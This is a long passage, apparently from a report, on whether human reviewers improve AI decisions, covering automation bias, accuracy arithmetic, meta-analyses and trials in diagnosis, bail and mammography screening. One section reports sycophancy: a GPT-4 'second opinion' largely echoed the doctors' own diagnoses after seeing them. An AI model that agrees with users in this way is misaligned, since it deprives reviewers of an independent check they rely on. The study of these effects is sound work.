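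Independent evidence addresses wrong answers more directly because it gives the reviewer something besides the AI's account to judge by. The clerk gets such evidence by phoning the loan applicant, and a doctor gets it by ordering another test. An explanation from the AI is not independent evidence, and behavioralengineer cites two experiments in which explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

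According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's researchers suggest that an agent should present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, since many specialists switched after taking a side. Turner would have the agent point out each choice and explain why the analyst might decide differently. This should make the choices visible, but a confident agent could still present one option more persuasively than the other.

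### Laboratory tasks and working reviewers

None of these experiments measured reviewers doing their normal jobs, where they could be better or worse at catching mistakes. People who know they are in an experiment may concentrate harder than they would at work, but they may also care less because no patient will suffer if they are wrong. A radiologist who has used the same software for two years may have learned that it confuses old scars with tumours, or may have stopped looking closely at the scans it clears. Working reviewers can often ask a colleague or open another file, but they may also have a queue of cases and a manager who tracks how many they finish.

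The heart-sound AI was wrong in half of its recommendations over the session, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the recommendations that one group saw. Most organisations would stop using a system that was wrong that often. People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, so detection rates in these experiments are probably higher than they would be with a reliable system.

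Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this difference in mammography in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. A hospital could use the same method to measure how many of its software's errors its radiologists miss, although this experiment did not involve reviewing an AI's answers.

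## Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

A reviewer can also make an AI's results worse. If a radiologist finds two tumours that the software missed but dismisses five that it correctly marked, she leaves three more tumours undiagnosed than the software would have alone. Counting only the software errors she caught would not show this.

### Corrections and wrong reversals

For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the person overturns. The accuracy of the pair is

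T = a + (1 − a)c − aw

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns only 5% of its correct answers. She sounds useful, but she makes both of these systems less accurate:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 40 |
| Correct answers overturned | 450 | 495 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 89.5% | 94.45% |
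| Break-even w | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Review breaks even when the corrections equal the wrong reversals, so (1 − a)c = aw, which gives

w = c(1 − a)/a

Review improves accuracy only if c/w exceeds a/(1 − a). When the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and when it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer in the table is only eight times as likely, so her review would lower accuracy in both cases.

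In practice, reviewers can introduce many more errors than they correct. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants' final answers were nine percentage points less accurate than the AI's, so they must have overturned at least a tenth of its correct recommendations.

A reviewer could object less often, but she would also catch fewer errors. Under the bell-curve model used for baggage screeners, the reviewer in the table would do best with the 90% system if she overturned only 1.1% of its correct answers. She would then catch 19% of its errors, and the pair would score 90.9%. With the 99% system, she would do best to overturn almost nothing, and she would raise accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point. To add more, she would have to get better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

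The comparison so far counts every error equally. Suppose the 40 errors she corrects in the 99% system are missed cancers, and the 495 reversals each send a healthy person for another scan. The pair is less accurate than the AI alone, but the review is still worthwhile if finding one cancer matters more than avoiding about 12 unnecessary scans.

The formula also works when an AI supports a person's judgement. The starting accuracy is then the person's, c is the share of their mistakes that the AI's help corrects, and w is the share of their right answers that the AI's help leads them to abandon.

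### Better than the person, or better than both

Researchers use two standards for success. The easier one is that the person does better with the AI than without it. The harder one is complementarity, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines as the pair making less error on a set of cases than either the person or the AI does alone.

Where the law requires a person to decide, the AI can't decide alone, so it is enough for the person with AI to do better than the person alone. Elsewhere, if the pair does better than the person but worse than the AI, that is a reason to consider leaving the person out.

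Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested both standards in a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

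| What the pair was compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The person, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

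On average, then, the AI helped people, but the better of the two would have done better still by working alone.

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when clearing or stopping a bag. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as text or images. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

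Results vary widely around the average, so it doesn't reliably predict how a person and an AI will do together in any one clinic or airport. The average also slightly understates the benefit of pairing them. Each pair is compared with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and when their abilities are close, that higher score is partly due to luck.

### Newer studies with generative AI

There was some reason to expect the loss to fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. They also recommended generative AI as a promising partner for creative work.

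Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 1,955 comparisons from experiments on generative AI in 420 papers, almost none of which were in their first analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces this loss to −0.20.

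Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten cannot show whether adding a person made the results better or worse than the AI's own.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this analysis, from searching for papers to copying out the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers did only small checks themselves. The age of the AI models studied is probably a bigger limitation, because the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and many of the models in them must be well behind those in use now.

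A person working with AI can do much worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained little from access to a model that did much better than they did.

Exploratory results in the 2026 analysis suggest that dividing the work may help. Pairs did better relative to the stronger partner alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so this still needs a controlled trial.

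### Different errors

As at the imaginary airport, a second judgement adds little when both parties fail on the same cases.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that combining doctors with language models clearly improved diagnosis. They used 2,133 cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, taken from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

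The physicians never saw the models' answers. A program merged the lists by scoring each diagnosis 1/r, where r is its rank on a list, and adding up the scores. It gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. Suppose, with equal weights, that a physician lists asthma and then pneumonia, one model lists bronchitis and then pneumonia, and another lists acid reflux and then pneumonia. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and the others score 1 each, so pneumonia comes first on the merged list although it was second on every original list.

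The researchers tested the merged lists on the 1,928 cases that at least five physicians had diagnosed. One physician and one model together did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the results further.

Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the best model did so in 34%. Both missed it in about 24%. If their misses had been independent, this figure would have been 17%, so the physicians and the model tended to miss the same cases. But in about 10% of all cases, the physician listed a correct diagnosis that the model had missed, and a good method of merging the lists could recover some of these diagnoses.

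Combining answers works better when a question has many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones match. Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong first choice than a physician and a model were. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* says the advantage of combining people and AI holds more for complex, open-ended questions than for yes-or-no decisions. In a yes-or-no decision, two parties who are both wrong always agree, and when they disagree, a weighted vote follows whichever has the greater weight. A person and an AI can therefore gain from voting on whether to open a bag only if the weights change from case to case, for instance with how confident each of them is.

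The study is strong evidence that doctors knew things these models did not, but much weaker evidence for output review or judgement support, because no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. The cases were also written, and editors had chosen them partly for their educational value. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The improvement was smallest for the best model, so today's much stronger models might gain less from a physician's list.

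*Confirmation bias* reports that a person with an AI did not beat the AI alone on three difficult tasks that Liu and colleagues tested in 2021, even when the cases were unlike those the AI had learned from. People might be expected to help most with such cases, but they may find them hard too, or may not notice that the AI can't handle them.

### Different information

One way to make the person's errors differ from the AI's is to give the person information the AI lacks. A pale patch on a chest X-ray, for example, could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation. Without a cough, blood and therefore cancer become more likely. CheXpert's input includes the X-ray but not whether the patient has a cough.

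Agarwal and colleagues measured the value of such information in an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with CheXpert's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Five experienced chest radiologists, who also saw the history, set the standard for a correct reading. The experiment is now partly out of date, since CheXpert dates from 2019 and the results were first released in 2023.

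The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the panel's verdicts. Seeing CheXpert's probabilities did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the probabilities, since their estimates moved 18% closer to CheXpert's when they saw them, and they spent about 4% longer on each case.

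The researchers compared accuracy using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It was 0.85 for CheXpert alone and 0.88 for a statistical formula that combined CheXpert's predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates. The radiologists had useful information that CheXpert lacked, but the benefit disappeared when they combined it with CheXpert's predictions themselves.

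### Knowing when to defer

Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.26, where an ideal reader would give it 1. They gave their own evidence 0.88. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though much of it came from the same X-ray.

Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist overconfident. In a hypothetical case, a disease affects one patient in ten, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 25%. Its report gives her no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the report as separate evidence, she triples the odds again to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

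The experiment produced a similar pattern. When CheXpert gave a middling probability, radiologists who saw it tended to raise their estimates, while an ideal reader would have lowered them. Their accuracy fell on these cases but rose when CheXpert was confident that a disease was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled out a disease. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

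Vaccaro and colleagues have a related explanation for why pairs gain when the person is stronger and lose when the AI is. People who are good at a task, they suggest, are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
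| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The formula illustrates how differently people used the same level of help. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, if they corrected 40% of its errors, they must have overturned about 20% of its right answers.

This explanation may not distinguish being good at a task from knowing how good you are. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither a radiologist's experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much the AI would help. But in Daniel Martin's 2026 replication with radiologists, those who better estimated their own accuracy gained more. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also includes a person's ability to tell when they are right as a separate factor in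 its mathematical model, alongside how far the person's errors overlap with the AI's.

If Martin's result holds up, a hospital might gain more from showing radiologists their own past results than from choosing the most accurate radiologists to work with the AI. It is less clear how much the AI can help. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over the person alone, but this does not show whether the pair did better than the AI alone. Referral by confidence can avoid the problem by taking the choice away from the person.

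### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Judges' decisions are hard to score for the same reason that loan refusals are. A defendant held in jail has little chance to commit a new offence, so nobody finds out whether releasing them would have been safe.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the defendant on a signature or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score based on the defendant's age and criminal history, leads to a recommendation of one or the other. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 cases.

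The researchers counted a release as a mistake if police arrested the defendant for a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble when released. They could not tell which bail decisions were mistakes, but they could measure how the score changed the number of these mistakes. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. Because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, that number is about the same in both. If the judge releases 600 of these 700 without the score and 580 with it, the score has led to 20 more unnecessary demands for bail.

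The score made no significant difference to the number of mistakes. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in roughly 25% when the judge had. The researchers later worked out the best rule for when to show the recommendation, but even that would have reduced the mistake rate by only about one percentage point.

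This does not fit the meta-analysis, in which pairs usually gained when the person was at least as good as the machine. A likely reason is that the score added little information. It summarizes the defendant's age and record, and the judge could probably see both in the file.

The score alone did not decide any defendant's case, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Using it alone would have led to unnecessary demands for bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is compared with a release followed by a new arrest. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100. The evidence clearly favours the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, and clearly favours neither at lower ratios.

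They also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to decide the cases from the same few facts, and it was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence of how a current model with access to the whole file would decide. The trial's results are also provisional because they cover only about 40% of the cases enrolled.

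## Whether the person should judge before seeing the AI's answer

The judge in Wisconsin saw the score before deciding. The court could instead have asked the judge for a provisional decision first and shown the score afterwards. Reordering these steps is one of the easiest changes an organisation can make, and organisations usually do it to stop people anchoring on the AI's answer.

### What an independent judgement adds

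Suppose two readers each judge the same 1,000 scans and each gets 800 right, with independent errors. Now suppose the second reader can see the first reader's answers and adopts them in half the cases where the two would have disagreed.

| | Second reader judges alone | Second reader sees the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| They disagree | 320 | 160 |
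| Share correct when they agree | 94% | 86% |

The second reader still gets 800 scans right, so a hospital that tracked only individual accuracy would not notice the change. But if the hospital accepts answers both readers agree on and sends disagreements to a third reader, 120 errors now get through instead of 40. The same arithmetic applies when the first reader is an AI.

Order matters because people find it hard to judge a scan as if they had not seen the AI's answer. A perfectly rational reader would combine that answer with their own evidence and reach the same estimate in either order.

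Judging first also eliminates most of the time people could save by checking an AI draft, and it may not help if the AI is much more accurate than the person.

### Cognitive forcing and explanations

Cognitive forcing can mean asking people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, making them wait for the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the simpler approach of explaining its recommendation.

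The researchers found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. Waiting or recording an answer also takes time on every case, including the many where the AI is right. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort, benefited more than others, so a reviewer who would rather just accept the AI's answer may benefit least.

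Explanations are a weaker safeguard because software can produce one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers, as in the experiment on persuasive explanations, and overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives them a score of 66%. If explanations make them accept ten percentage points more of both, their score rises to 72%, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would have scored 80% by accepting every answer.

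Later experiments give less support to requiring people to judge before they see the AI's answer. In the heart-sound study, judging first did not help when the AI failed completely, and many of the specialists who worked with Claude Code took a position and then switched to the agent's.

### Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after, in a study of 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps.

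The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. They randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In one, doctors could use the AI from the start. In the other, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
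| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. That difference is statistically significant, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

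Doctors who answered first took slightly longer per case (688 seconds against 631), but this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At least 96% of the doctors in each group enjoyed working with the tool, so the study did not show the dissatisfaction that Buçinca and colleagues found.

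The results somewhat favour showing the AI's answer first, but this AI scored higher on average than either group of doctors, so doctors who moved towards its answers usually improved their scores. Among those who saw its answer second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose 52 times and fell 12 times. A less accurate AI might have reversed the result, and six cases are too few to show how often doctors would have caught its mistakes.

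The AI's analysis was also not reliably independent of the doctor's. Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. Its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases. When the model had not seen a doctor's answers, this happened in only one of 29. Everett and colleagues link the overlap to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

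In one group the doctors might have been anchored on the AI, and in the other the AI was anchored on the doctors, so neither group had two independent judgements. A hospital could get independent judgements by running the model on the case before showing it the doctor's answer, and hiding the model's result until the doctor has finished.

### A warning only when something looks wrong

A busy clinic may not have time to read a second opinion on every patient. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that interrupts clinicians only when it detects a serious problem. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship.

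*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a clinical officer's work but leaves every decision to the officer. Each time the officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can read or ignore. If a red warning pops up, the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

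Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. A second opinion can come too late, even if the officer agrees with it. An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when officers asked for it, which they did in only about 60% of visits.

The study covered 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. The share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in that group, so officers may have learned to avoid the errors. They may also have learned what to write down, since a missing vital sign was enough to trigger a warning. Several of the researchers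 work for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later randomised trial at Penda looked at patients' health more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic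 supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's.

The tool improved the notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the researchers found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics or antimalarials, or managed high blood pressure.

Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. An expert panel judged about 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%. Anchoring on the AI is not the main problem here. A person who has already made a plan may hold to it too firmly, and judging first might make that worse.

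### Better notes without better care

A study in Nigeria suggests one reason better notes might not help patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano draft care plans and then revise them after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

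The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results also showed little improvement. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

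The AI gets its information from the health worker's notes, so, like anyone who reads only those notes, it can't tell that the worker forgot to ask about a symptom. Its second opinion therefore shares some of the worker's errors, even if it isn't biased towards agreeing with the worker. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'.

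The workers were also poor at choosing among the AI's suggestions, even though they had written their own plan first and had been told in training that the feedback might be wrong. They received an average of 3.75 suggestions per patient and followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

This conflicts with the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues reported, though the two studies measured different things. Korom's reviewers judged records, while the doctors in Kano had seen the patients. The health workers in Kano were also less highly trained, and saw many patients they would normally have referred to a doctor. No group in the Kenyan or Nigerian studies saw the AI's plan first, so the studies test whether a second opinion helps but not whether it should come earlier.

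### Sweden: the AI's score comes first

Studies of breast screening are much larger, but they compare whole workflows. Many European programmes, like Britain's, use two readers and recall women with suspicious results for further tests.

In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only at the end of their reading.

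Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, deliberately showed radiologists the AI's risk score before they read the mammograms, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped that knowing the risk would help radiologists recall fewer healthy women with lower scores and miss fewer cancers in women with the highest score. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of those with a score of 10, one in 212 of those with 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 of those with 7 or less.

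This is sensible if the radiologist's evidence is separate from the score. Suppose a faint shadow multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. It raises a one-in-14 risk to about 43%, but a one-in-5,000 risk to only about 0.2%. But if the score is high because of the same shadow, the radiologist would count it twice, as the radiologists who used CheXpert seem to have done.

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). The radiologists used their own judgement as well as the score. They recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk, although the researchers had told them to recall all of these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

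Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. If interval cancers count as misses, screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

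Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless.

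None of these results can be attributed to the order alone, because the trial also changed the number of readers and gave them a score, marks and an instruction to recall the highest-risk women. In the comparison group, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that part of Sweden, so the two judgements were not independent.

### Germany: the warning comes last

In Germany's PRAIM study, software from the company Vara gave its assessment before the radiologist's on some scans and after it on others. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software tagged the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" before anyone read them. It gave no advance warning about the most suspicious scans, but if a radiologist dismissed one,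 an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 | 1,679 | 1,202 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 (adjusted) | 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 11,603 | 7,727 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 (adjusted) | 38.3 (adjusted) |
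| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | Two per woman | Two per woman |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Awaiting follow-up | Awaiting follow-up |

The alert is close to the second look that Doctorow recommends. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, a far higher rate than second looks would have at the imaginary airport, because Vara's software reserved alerts for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. The researchers say that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts, though the second radiologist may have flagged some of those scans anyway.

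Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right. Follow-up of these women should help show whether the radiologists spared them needless tests or dismissed real cancers.

The comparison is weaker than in MASAI, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the "normal" scans with it and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis. The AI group had more recalls before statistical adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4), but slightly fewer after it. The adjustment also widened the gap in cancers found, which had been 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000. The result held up in several checks, but it depends on the statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

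More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern there than in MASAI.

In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, so the AI did not reduce the number of readings. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, but the study could not time readings without the AI. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" scans, which would have automated the decision for more than half of the women. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI.

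### Automation bias in mammography

Older detection software misled even experienced physicians in Alberdi's study. Both newer designs could also mislead radiologists, since a low score or a "normal" tag gives them a reason to look less carefully.

Lång and colleagues concluded that MASAI had not introduced a harmful automation bias because false alarms did not rise. But a radiologist who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers, which would not show up as false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are better evidence, and they did not rise either. Even so, radiologists could have missed more cancers in low-scoring scans and fewer in high-scoring ones, leaving the total no higher. Counting interval cancers separately for each score would show whether this happened.

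PRAIM's figures allow a rough check of whether a "normal" tag leads radiologists to miss cancers. Among scans that the software tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the other group (0.23 per 1,000). If the tag caused the difference, it led radiologists in the AI group to miss about 16 cancers, compared with the 204 found after an alert. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, and the groups were not randomised. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal tags (1.2% against 1.1%), whereas complacency would be expected to lower that share.

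Reliance could grow with experience. In the MASAI trial, cancer detection increased by 20% in the first analysis, which covered about 80,000 women, and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could itself lead to over-reliance later.

### Keeping the AI as a separate reader

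Screening programmes can avoid anchoring by keeping the AI's result from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan went to a consensus meeting if the AI's score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This is the "either may object" rule with a meeting to filter out false alarms.

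According to the summary by Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. In Hungary, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added AI as an extra reader after the usual two and found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*).

MASAI, which gave radiologists the AI's scores early, had a much larger gain (29%) than ScreenTrustCAD, which kept the readings separate. We would expect the opposite if anchoring were the main obstacle. Hernström and colleagues think the difference could be because MASAI's radiologists had the AI's information while they were reading, or because the software was different. The programmes also differed in their readers, thresholds and how many cancers they were finding beforehand, so the comparison can't show which order is better.

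A fairer test would use the same software and the same radiologists, and change only when they see the score. This would need little extra setup. In MASAI, the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. A screening programme could also use a die roll to decide whether they see the score before or after they read the scans.

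## Baggage X-ray screening

Radiologists in the Swedish and German studies found cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. Bombs in cabin baggage are far rarer, and the screener has only seconds to judge each image. Like hospitals, airports must decide what the software shows the person and which verdict counts when the two differ.

### At the belt

At most airports, passengers take out their laptops before putting their bags in trays, which go through an X-ray machine. Older machines show each bag from one angle and newer ones from two. The newest use computed tomography (CT), which produces a 3D image that the screener can rotate. Many airports give the screener 15 seconds to clear the bag or send it for a further search, where another officer tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

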